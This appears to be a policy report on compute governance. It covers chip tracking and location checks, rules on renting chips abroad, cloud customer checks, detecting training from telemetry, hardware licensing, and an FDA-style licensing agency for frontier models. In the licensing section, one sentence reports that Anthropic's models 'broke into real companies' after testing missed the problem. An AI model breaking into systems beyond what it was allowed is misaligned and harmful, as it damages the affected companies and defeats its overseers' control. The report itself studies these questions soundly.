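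The flexibility that helped the bill advance may also weaken it. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections needn't be random or at short notice. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The bill's effectiveness therefore depends largely on which methods the Commerce Department accepts. If the department followed CSET's four criteria, it would reject inventory software that a company runs without outside checks.

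The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, told lawmakers in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) recounts an interview in MIT Technology Review in which Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said the company's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

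A sponsor's memory of a private conversation is weak evidence, but Nvidia's later conduct supports the sponsor's account. On November 30 the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking the identity and location of chips. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the results will support BIS audits. Nvidia would probably not require this of its customers if it thought location checks were infeasible.

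Fleet Intelligence doesn't show whether the checks would work against a determined smuggler. It relies on attestation, in which a chip signs statements about itself, and Nvidia says only its two newest chip generations support this. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were Blackwells, they would be only about 1 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses.

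Industry groups also argue that foreign customers may distrust chips that report their location and might switch to Chinese ones. Supporters answer that the bill doesn't allow BIS to shut chips down remotely. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill specifies that it should not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. This answers the fear that Washington could turn off a customer's data center, but some customers may still object to being tracked.

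R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) raises a different objection, that tracking chips could make them less secure. The secret key sits in a protected part of the chip meant to keep data safe even from the computer's own operating system. To answer location checks, that part would need a new connection to the outside, which hackers might exploit. Attackers could also flood the servers with traffic so that they couldn't take measurements, or interfere with the network to distort the delays.

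CSET recommends putting the checks in firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, as a compromise on security. Building them into hardware would be safest but wouldn't help with chips already in use, while ordinary software would be cheapest but easiest to tamper with. R Street calls firmware merely the least bad choice.

R Street is right that adding any function to the protected part of a chip creates some risk, and the government should test the design before requiring it on millions of chips. But it overstates the risk in claiming that the change would entirely defeat the protected area's purpose. A location check needs a signed reply and a time measurement, and Transformer reports that it can work without exposing the data a chip is processing. Center for AI Safety notes that, for especially sensitive sites, the bill would let data centers with no internet connection use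 on-site audits instead.

The bill's supporters have the stronger argument that governments can locate most newly exported chips. It is less clear whether knowing a chip's location is enough. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which would report the same location whether it was serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

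### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can rent them. If it rents 30,000 H100s in a Malaysian data center for 100 days, it can train a model as large as Heron and download the weights without any chip entering China. American rules generally allowed such rentals until late 2026, except for certain uses and for companies on sanctions lists. Epoch's smuggling estimate doesn't include rented chips, so it understates how much American computing power Chinese companies can use.

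At the December hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

BIS had responded to the problem the month before with a new rule, which took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around its limits on shipping chips. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

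The rule defines "significant" in units of total processing performance, which multiply a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The Malaysian rental in the example would be almost 40 times the limit. At the speed assumed for Heron, 760 H100s running for a year would perform about 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. The rule would therefore prevent the largest training runs but still allow serious work, especially since some of Anthropic's leading models took far less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

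The rule counts linked data centers together, so a cloud company can't avoid the limit just by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. The rule also covers a data center that starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that were already over the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat should matter to a cloud company that expects to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but it matters less to one that already has all the chips it wants.

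BIS also began requiring licenses to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States can qualify for an exception, but the exporter has to report the shipment. The license requirement lets BIS examine buyers before the chips leave, but it also gives the agency many more applications to process.

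Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's statements about whether earlier rentals were lawful are open to challenge. The defense bill would strengthen the rule's legal basis by directing the Commerce Department to require licenses for remote access.

Restrictions on renting chips will be harder to enforce than rules against smuggling, because a rented chip stays where its owner said it would be. A Malaysian data center that rented all its chips to a Chinese company would still pass a signal-delay check. BIS would have to find out who the customers are and who ultimately owns them, and a customer that wants to hide this can rent through a company registered in another country.

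## Can chips and cloud providers enforce rules on training?

A cloud company can learn who is renting its chips more easily than BIS can, because it signs the contracts, sends the bills and runs the machines. Many proposals for regulating AI training therefore rely on cloud companies to check their customers. Others would build checks into the chips themselves, which would also work when a developer owns its data center. Both kinds of proposal are meant to establish what a chip is computing, not just where it is.

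### Know-your-customer rules and metering

A know-your-customer rule works much like the duty on banks to find out who is opening an account. As Ansari describes it, a cloud company would have to find out who the customer is, who really owns it, who its key staff are and what it wants the chips for before renting it a large amount of compute. The provider would trace Alder's shareholders up to whoever controls the company and ask about its plans for Heron.

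President Biden's 2023 executive order called for American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out but hadn't finished it when the Trump administration repealed the order. The November 2026 rule on remote access gives data centers abroad a reason to make similar checks, because their supply of American chips may now depend on where their customers' parent companies are headquartered.

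Metering is easier, because providers already record each customer's chip-hours for billing. At the speed assumed for Heron, an H100 performs about 1.4×10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a customer needs about 7 million chip-hours to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Alder's 30,000 chips use 720,000 chip-hours a day, so Alder would reach the threshold in less than ten days.

Ansari describes a proposal by the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold. A warning at the halfway point would come on Alder's fifth day. The provider could then ask whether Alder had notified the European Commission, and suspend its account if it hadn't. Cloud companies already suspend customers for other reasons, so suspending Alder would need no new technology.

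The count is only complete if Alder rents from a single provider. Kryś and colleagues thought in 2025 that work on know-your-customer schemes and monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with customers who split a training run across several clouds. An agency that received reports from every provider could add them up, much as financial authorities do with banks' reports of large cash transactions. The agency would need to protect the resulting list of every big AI project in the country well.

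Some providers may also prefer not to know who their customers are. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose missing chips feature in Epoch's smuggling estimate, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. If the suspicions are right, a know-your-customer rule would have relied on Megaspeed to report its own business. Some of the largest developers, including Google, train models in their own data centers, where no outside provider can check them.

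### Telling training from other work

A customer with 30,000 chips may be training a model, running a finished chatbot for millions of people or simulating the climate. Enforcing a rule on training requires a way to tell these uses apart, preferably without reading the customer's code or data.

Training uses computers in ways that help with enforcement. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation and energy as processing it with a finished model, because the computer also has to work out how to change the parameters. A large training run also tends to keep its chips near full speed for long periods while they exchange data in regular patterns.

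In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether these differences show up in measurements that Nvidia chips already produce. They recorded nine readings from each chip once a second: how busy its processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, its power draw, its temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data moved in and out. None of these readings reveals the customer's code, training data or model weights.

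The researchers collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 data-center chip. In 867 of the runs the chips were training models, and in 352 they were running finished ones. The other 185 covered idle chips and work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers then trained a classifier that combines the votes of 400 decision trees to judge whether a chip was training a model from 30 seconds of readings.

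The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It recognized 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else.

Well over half of the runs in the study were training, so that false-alarm rate matters more in a real cloud, where training is likely rarer. Suppose a provider has 10,000 jobs and only 500 are training. The classifier would correctly flag about 495 of those, but it would also flag about 291 of the other 9,500, so 37 percent of its flags would be wrong. A provider could avoid most of these false alarms by checking only customers who use enough chips to come near a threshold. It could also flag only the jobs that the classifier rates as most likely to be training, but it would then miss more training.

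The study's largest machines had eight chips, so it doesn't show how well the method works on a cluster like Heron's. Reinforcement learning may be harder to detect, because a model attempting tasks uses the same kind of computation as one answering customers. Ansari expects training and ordinary use could become harder to tell apart. A classifier built around pretraining might then miss a growing share of the work that makes models more capable.

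The accuracy figures also assume that nobody can forge the readings. This is reasonable in a cloud, where the provider controls the machines and the customer controls only its own programs. But a developer that owns its chips also controls the software that reports the readings. According to Rahman and Tajdari, a regulator monitoring such a developer would need a protected way to read the chip's sensors, a signature on the data, and proof that nobody had altered the monitoring program.

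### Signed reports from the chip

Attestation can supply the signature and the proof. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and publishes a matching public key. When the chip starts, it checks that its low-level software is signed by the manufacturer. It then produces a report on the software it is running, signed with the secret key. Only the secret key can produce this signature, which anyone can verify with the public key. The H100 already has this feature, which Nvidia built so that cloud customers could keep their data private from the cloud company.

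O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how regulators could use signed reports. A chip could sign a count of its operations, and a regulator could add up the counts from a whole cluster and compare the total with a compute threshold. A developer could also prove facts about a training run, such as that it left out a banned dataset or included a certain safety test, without revealing the model or the data.

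Counting operations is closer to practical use than proving such facts. The H100 has counters for operations, memory use and data transfers, but Ansari considers their readings weak evidence when a chip's owner may be dishonest, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging. More detailed proofs would need protected computing across a whole cluster. In April 2026, Ansari found that the protected computing available on AI chips didn't yet cover jobs that use many chips, and training a frontier model may take tens of thousands.

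The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit has proposed a different kind of proof. During training, the chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model and record a digital fingerprint of it. An inspector could later choose a short stretch of the run, repeat it with the developer's data and check that the result matched the next snapshot. Inspectors would also search the logs of a sample of chips for training the developer hadn't declared. They could sample only chips they knew about, so the method depends on a good chip registry.

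### Chips that stop without permission

Other designs would stop a forbidden training run instead of reporting it. Under "offline licensing", a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid license. This license is a small signed file that allows a fixed amount of computation. It is separate from the permission a developer might need to train or release a model.

The chip needs a meter to count its work, a way to check the license's signature, and a mechanism that slows it down or stops it when the allowance runs out. Each license names the chip it is for and carries a serial number, so the owner can't copy it to another chip or use it twice.

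At the speed assumed for Heron, each of Alder's chips performs about 10²¹ operations in 30 days. If the regulator licensed each chip for that many operations and then refused to renew the licenses, Heron would have received about 3×10²⁵ FLOP of training, or 30 percent of the plan. In one design from the research organization RAND, an unlicensed chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. The remaining 70 days of training would take 7,000 days, or about 19 years. Shorter licenses would let the regulator stop a run sooner, but daily renewals for Alder's chips would require 3 million licenses over 100 days.

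Intel already sells licenses that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, under the name Intel On Demand, which shows that the basic method works commercially. But attackers would have reason to spend far more on defeating an AI license, because doing so could let them train a banned model rather than just avoid paying for a feature.

Regulators could also limit how chips connect. Training a large model normally requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, and chips that can't do this remain useful for smaller jobs. In the "fixed set" design, the manufacturer groups chips into a pod with fast connections inside it and slow ones to everything else. Ansari mentions a proposal, which grew out of a BIS request for comments, to limit connections outside the pod to less than one gigabyte a second. In another design, each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects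 to and limits their number. Only the regulator can raise that limit.

Fixed pods would be awkward to maintain. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites Meta's record of 419 hardware failures in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, Heron's run would have about 1,400 failures, and each pod would need a secure way to accept replacement parts.

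The right rule may change after the chips are built, which is a problem for all of these designs. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a device whose rules could be updated. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a small secure processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the secure processor, which could inspect, encrypt or block it. The processor could cap the total computation in a training run, demand a valid license for large jobs, or require the developer to include a standard set of tests. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and permanently disable the chip.

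The designers also tried to limit what a government could do with the device. Anyone could examine its design and code. A new rule would take effect only if enough members of an agreed group signed it, for example five governments out of seven. The device wouldn't send information to anyone without its owner's permission. It might have to install an update about every three months to keep working, but an owner who objected to new rules could switch permanently to a minimal set, such as a limit on cluster size.

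Petrie and colleagues were confident in 2024 that some version of this was feasible, but expected the research and development to take several years. They were also working on a demonstration model that would cost less than $5,000 a unit and wasn't intended to be fully secure. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much the secure processor would slow down the AI chip. The device can enforce only rules that a computer can check, so it can count operations but not determine whether a model would be too dangerous to train.

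### What works now, and how long new chips take

Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. At least eight could be put into practice now in some form, and most of those rely on records, visits or existing legal powers:

| Readiness | Examples | New chips needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records; recognizing training in a cooperative cloud; power monitoring; inspections; suspending cloud customers | No |
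| Needs engineering | Know-your-customer checks that work across providers; a chip registry; location checks by software | Mostly no |
| Needs research and development | Secure operation counters; proof of how a developer trained a model; expiring chip licenses; flexible guarantees | Mostly yes |
| Speculative | Connection limits built into chips; training runs that start only if several governments sign | Yes |

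Governments can therefore already do a lot with the help of honest cloud companies, but most mechanisms for remotely controlling an uncooperative chip owner need new hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. If a government adopted a requirement at the end of 2026, metering would not be widespread enough until some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

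Fast growth in the number and speed of chips could shorten the second stage. If every new chip has the feature and nobody retires an old one, the share of installed computing power that has it is

share = 1 − g⁻ᵗ

where g is the factor by which installed computing power grows each year and t is the number of years since the new chips went on sale.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Half has the feature after | 90 percent has it after |
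|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 2-fold | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 0.6 years | 2.1 years |

If computing power doubles every year, most of it would have the feature by some point between mid-2029 and the end of 2031. That is sooner than the estimate Ansari cites, but slow compared with progress in algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it would fall about 13-fold by the earlier date and 180-fold by the later one.

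Even 90 percent coverage would leave many older chips uncovered. Epoch's smuggling figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for more than 700 clusters like the one that trained Heron. Those chips will eventually wear out, but until then they could train increasingly capable models as algorithms improve. O'Gara and colleagues therefore particularly value measures that also work on chips already in use.

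Telemetry is the best candidate. Every Nvidia chip since the Pascal generation of 2016 produces the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already combines server telemetry with signal delays to locate chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Extending such a tool to monitor training would be far quicker than replacing the chips, though the readings would be only as trustworthy as the owner's software.

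### Tampering by the owner

Chip security usually protects an owner's data from outsiders. A chip that enforces rules on its owner has to resist the owner, who keeps it in their own building and can spend months tampering with it. The theft of secret keys that Tee and Happel warn about would undermine a chip's signed reports about its work as well as its location.

Ansari argues that how much security chips need depends on the attacker. A company trying to avoid reporting costs will mostly look for software flaws, and the protections on recent chips already make this difficult. A well-funded criminal group might attack some chips physically. A government laboratory could probably defeat the protections on any single chip, but repeating the work on thousands would be slow and expensive. States pose a greater danger if they can plant a flaw during design or manufacture, because it would affect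 every chip.

Ansari concludes that protection can be imperfect, but should make cheating cost more than compliance and leave traces that inspectors can find if a state tampers with its own chips. This seems right for physical attacks, since Alder would have to alter 30,000 chips to train Heron in secret. It is less reassuring for software flaws, because once someone finds a way around a limit, others can copy it at almost no cost.

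Nvidia has tried before to limit what its chips can be used for. In 2021 it began selling gaming cards that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed roughly in half, so that miners would leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that switched off the limit on one model. By mid-2022, miners could download programs that restored full speed on the other cards.

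The mining limiter is a close precedent for a chip that recognizes a forbidden job and slows it down. It was not meant to protect national security, and a better design might have lasted longer. But it failed because of a company's mistake and freely shared software, and nobody needed an expensive laboratory to defeat it.

Stronger protection could also harm honest owners. O'Gara and colleagues point out that even rare false alarms from a tamper-detecting enclosure could disrupt training in a cluster of thousands of chips. If the enclosure destroys the chip when triggered, each false alarm on an H100 would cost about $25,000.

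### Training across many small sites

Several of these methods assume that a large training run takes place in one large data center. Kryś and colleagues describe two alternatives. In "distributed" training, one organization coordinates chips at several sites. Some leading developers already do this, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. In "decentralized" training, volunteers contribute chips over the internet and, in the most ambitious version, no central organization could shut the project down.

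Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined, well-funded developer could train models above existing compute thresholds by spreading the training across many sites, each too small for regulators to notice, though at a much higher cost.

Rahman recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed. Proposals generally measure how many operations a cluster can perform each second, but a site that helps train a large model also has to hold the model, or a good part of it, in memory. A memory limit would therefore force the developer to use smaller models or less efficient arrangements. However, a threshold low enough to cover small sites would also cover many universities and ordinary businesses, so registration would have to be very simple.

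Chip tracking would help more, because spreading out a training run wastes computing power, so the developer needs more chips in total. A registry that covered most of the world's chips would make it hard to gather that many without leaving a gap in the records. If the chips also responded to location checks, officials could find the sites and would have a warning if many chips stopped responding.

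Financial records offer another way to find a secret project. A developer that split its purchases among many companies would still have to pay for chips, electricity and rent, and those payments could link the companies. Money-laundering investigators already look for such links.

A project with many sites also needs many people, any of whom might report it. Suppose 100 employees know enough to do so, and each has a 1 percent chance of coming forward in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent in the first year and 87 percent over two years. Rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers would raise those odds. But employees don't decide independently, and a government running a secret project could frighten all of them at once, so whistleblowing will probably work better against companies than against states.

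Rahman is more doubtful about capping internet speeds or monitoring traffic. A cap tight enough to matter would also affect ordinary households, and encryption hides what the traffic contains.

Computing power still matters. Kryś and colleagues stress that the new methods reduce communication between chips but not the amount of computation a model needs. A country or company with few chips can't make up for the shortage by spreading them out.

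### Remote shutdown, privacy and foreign trust

If a regulator can stop a chip remotely, anyone who steals the regulator's signing key might do the same. A fault in the licensing system could also shut down data centers whose owners had broken no rules, including those that serve hospitals or banks. Longer licenses would give owners more time to deal with a fault, but they would also let a forbidden training run continue for longer.

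Foreign customers also worry that the United States might use the power against them. In July 2025, two months after members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Nvidia also argued publicly that kill switches would help hackers and hostile states.

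The bill was far from becoming law and didn't require a kill switch, so even discussing controls on chips may reduce trust in them. But China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to cast doubt on Nvidia's chips regardless of what Congress did.

The United States has lost foreign and domestic trust over a chip before. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the government obtain a copy of the key with legal authorization. Civil liberties groups objected, and companies feared that foreigners wouldn't buy American equipment that the U.S. government could listen in on. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Few people bought the chip, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

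A meter that counts operations is much less intrusive than a key to private conversations. Clipper's designers also kept its encryption method secret, whereas Petrie and colleagues would publish theirs so that researchers could look for flaws before anyone relied on it. Buyers in the 1990s could easily choose other encryption, while buyers of the best AI chips have few alternatives. The lack of alternatives makes a requirement easier to impose today, but it also gives other countries a stronger reason to develop their own chips, which an American rule might not cover.

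Sharing control among several governments would reduce the fear of American misuse, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out the details. If five of seven governments must approve an update, any three can block it, even when it fixes an urgent security flaw.

Monitoring raises fewer fears of a shutdown but more concern about privacy. Power readings can show when a company is training, how many chips it is using and for how long, though they don't reveal the model's weights. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service would value those details. A cloud company could limit the exposure by analyzing the readings itself and telling the government only about customers who come near a threshold.

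O'Gara and colleagues argue that trustworthy monitoring could also benefit foreign buyers, because a government that can check how exported chips are used has less reason to restrict their sale. A data center in Malaysia, which now generally needs an American license for advanced chips, might accept monitoring in exchange for easier access. It would have more reason to refuse a remote switch, which Washington could use to disable the chips if relations with Malaysia deteriorated.

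## Could a licensing agency tell which models are safe to release?

Someone has to test a finished model to find out whether it would help a person build a weapon, because a chip can't detect this. Under a licensing law, a government agency would judge the results.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an independent body that would license the developers of advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of AI for risky uses, such as face recognition. Companies would have to test their models before release and report incidents afterward. Congress never turned the framework into law.

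*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was the fullest early case for regulating frontier models. It was written by a group of 24 that included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The group argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. They expected voluntary standards to help but not to be enough. A government could give a regulator the power to punish unsafe companies, or require a license to release a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. The group didn't choose between these options and admitted its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

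### Where a license could apply

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes licenses for three stages: setting up the hardware, training and release. In the Heron example, the cloud provider would need a license for its data center, and Alder would need one to train the model there and another to release it. Some later proposals also cover internal use.

| Stage | What permission could depend on | What the agency would need |
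|---|---|---|
| Data center | Protection against theft and sabotage | Security inspectors; a list of large clusters |
| Training | Security of the weights; tests at intervals during the run | Notice before the run; access to partly trained models |
| Internal use | Tests for unauthorized actions; live monitoring | Regular access to company records and staff |
| Release | Tests for dangerous abilities; working safeguards | Expert testers; secret information about weapons; a rule for updates |

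A training license would be the hardest for the agency to judge, because the model doesn't exist yet. The agency could check Alder's security in advance and test Heron during training, but stopping the run for each test would be expensive. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for a run of this size, Alder pays about $700,000 a day for its chips, so a 30-day pause would cost about $21 million. It would be cheaper to test saved copies while training continues, and to order a halt only if the tests found something alarming.

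When Alder applies for a release license, the agency has a finished model to test. But somebody may already have stolen the weights by then, so Smith wants requirements at every stage. Smith also thinks speed may be the most important quality in a licensing agency, ahead of money and expertise.

### Why approval works for medicines

Many of these proposals borrow from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the FDA's method "approval regulation", in which a company has to test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it.

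The testing and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would gather by choice, so the company tests more. It also follows the regulator's instructions for running the trials, because it needs the regulator to accept the results. Since drug companies earn the most from their newest drugs, a company that misleads the regulator today puts its next product at risk.

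Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make this possible. The regulator knows what the product is (a particular molecule) and which company is responsible for it. Companies must register a drug before they test it on people, so officials know about the trials. Unapproved drugs are hard to sell on a large scale, partly because insurers won't pay for them. So few companies work on any one disease that officials can keep track of them.

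Doctors know what usually goes wrong with a new drug, such as liver damage, and can measure how often it happens. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one case.

### Why AI fits the model poorly

Heron is much less fixed than a drug molecule, because Alder or a customer can change what it can do after release. The agency would have to decide whether evidence about one version applies to another. A customer who changes the model may also lack the staff and inside information to test it. Developing a model is risky even if the developer decides not to release it, because a thief can still use it, whereas a failed drug can sit on a shelf for years without hurting anyone.

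The kinds of harm are also less certain. Officials can describe some possible harms but can't say how likely they are, and there are others that nobody has thought of yet. Testers try to find such problems by "red-teaming", or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

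Finally, a dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, but a model that helps someone make a contagious pathogen could harm people in countries where nobody uses the model. A strict agency in one country therefore gives limited protection if developers can move to a country with weaker rules.

Even the FDA doesn't always get the tests it asks for. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose manufacturers made 85 commitments to do further studies and had fulfilled 26 of them five years later. AI companies reveal far less about themselves than drug companies or banks do, so an AI agency would have more trouble noticing missing tests.

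Some of the conditions do suit AI. Frontier developers release new models often, so they would need the agency's goodwill at least as much as drug companies do. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, and cloud providers can see those runs. Carpenter and Ezell accept that both facts would make approval easier, but they think the biggest obstacle may be the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk.

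An agency can identify some unsafe models, because one convincing demonstration that a model can help with a biological weapon may be enough to refuse a license. But it can't show that a model is safe, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions, as Anthropic's testers did before its models broke into real companies. A license should therefore mean only that the agency looked hard and found no good reason to refuse, and the agency should be able to suspend it quickly. The agency should demand stronger evidence before letting a developer publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterward.

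### What regulators could still borrow

Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval regulation is impossible for AI. Medicines didn't meet all the conditions at first either. A 1906 law let the American government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not block most of them before sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and Congress didn't require proof that they work until 1962. Officials and scientists spent those decades learning how to run trials.

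AI regulators could start with similarly light duties, such as registration and incident reports, and use what they learn to write better tests. They could also borrow the "surrogate endpoint" from medicine. Cancer researchers sometimes measure whether a tumor shrinks because measuring how long patients live would take too long. Similarly, an AI evaluator could measure whether a model helps novices with difficult but harmless laboratory work instead of whether it helps them make a weapon. Medical researchers still disagree about how well surrogates predict the outcomes that matter, and there would be even less evidence to settle the question for AI.

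Competition between countries doesn't necessarily weaken their rules. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation, but it moved toward the American standard, and many observers now consider it the stricter of the two.

If an agency learns gradually, the first serious mistake could be a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge this and say the worst risks may call for stricter rules from the start. The FDA's history suggests that regulators can learn, but slowly. It took 56 years to get from the 1906 law to the 1962 one.

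### Does cheaper training defeat licensing?

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) makes the best-known argument against licensing: malicious developers can ignore the requirement. A government could watch data centers for unlicensed training, but as training gets cheaper it would have to watch more and more of them. Eventually too many people could afford to train a dangerous model for anyone to police them. The paper argues that licensing would work for "a few years" at most, and that enforcing it even for that long would give governments extraordinary powers.

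They note that the cost of training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They also estimate that Falcon, one of the best open-weight language models in mid-2023, cost less than $1 million to train, using 384 chips for 60 days.

The Falcon figure depends on the hourly price of chips. The run used about 553,000 chip-hours, which would cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million at the quoted range of $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, though large customers usually pay less. Falcon also wasn't a frontier model. The version described took about 2.4×10²³ operations to train, roughly 1/400 as many as Heron. Its cost shows that a useful model was cheap to train in 2023, but is little guide to the cost of training the most capable ones.

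The general point holds up better. A 44-fold fall in seven years means costs halved about every 15 months, and the cost of training language models has been falling faster than that. At the pace Epoch AI estimated for algorithms, and with chips also getting cheaper, a $70 million capability would cost $10 million after about a year and a half and $100,000 after a little less than five years, so "a few years" was a good estimate.

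But a few years can be valuable, because defenders can use them to fix software flaws or tighten controls on laboratories that make DNA to order. The delay is worth less where defenders have no good way to use the time. The agency would also keep reviewing newer models after one capability became cheap, and each new capability would arrive with its own delay.

Kapoor and Narayanan also object that licensing would leave a handful of companies in control of the best models. Thousands of products might then share the same security flaw, and a job applicant rejected by one company's software might be rejected everywhere. Those few developers would also have great influence over what people can say to chatbots and what they hear back. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have academics, companies and nonprofits develop and test leading models.

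The two complaints conflict if they are about the same people, because a license that anyone can ignore doesn't protect large companies from competition. But both could be true of different people, because an honest startup would give up while a criminal group or a foreign government carried on.

The two criticisms also apply most strongly at different times. While a capability costs $70 million, the agency has few developers to watch, and the price alone excludes most startups and universities. Once it costs $1 million, a license requirement would exclude many more honest developers and be much harder to enforce. The agency should therefore stop requiring licenses for a capability once it is cheap and widely available, because otherwise both criticisms would eventually be justified.

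Guha and colleagues also doubted that licensing would work. An agency needs a standard for granting licenses, and researchers hadn't agreed on how to measure whether a general-purpose model is safe. Refusing a license achieves little if the applicant's customers can download a similar model. Guha and colleagues also worried that licensing might shut out competitors and that the government might not be able to hire enough experts. Better tests would help an agency set a standard, though no test yet gives the kind of assurance that a drug trial does. How hard it would be to hire enough experts depends heavily on who does the testing.

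### A government laboratory, private verifiers or an industry body

By mid-2026 the leading companies broadly agreed that someone should check their models, but disagreed about who should do it. On a Lawfare podcast, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations described three proposals. Anthropic's chief executive wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, Altman preferred international rules modeled on nuclear governance, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

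The simplest choice would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that already tests models when companies volunteer them. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) notes that a government body can easily use secret information about weapons and hacking. But CAISI's budget is only $15 million. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) estimates that a top AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so the whole budget would pay for about 15 of them and leave nothing for computers. Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. A government could also misuse its veto for political ends, a danger Sexton sees in the June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models off the market.

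The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would give the work to private companies called independent verification organizations. The Commerce Department would license these verifiers instead of the models. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier. The verifier would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to report to the developer and the government at least every six months. The reports would have to cover models that the developer uses only internally.

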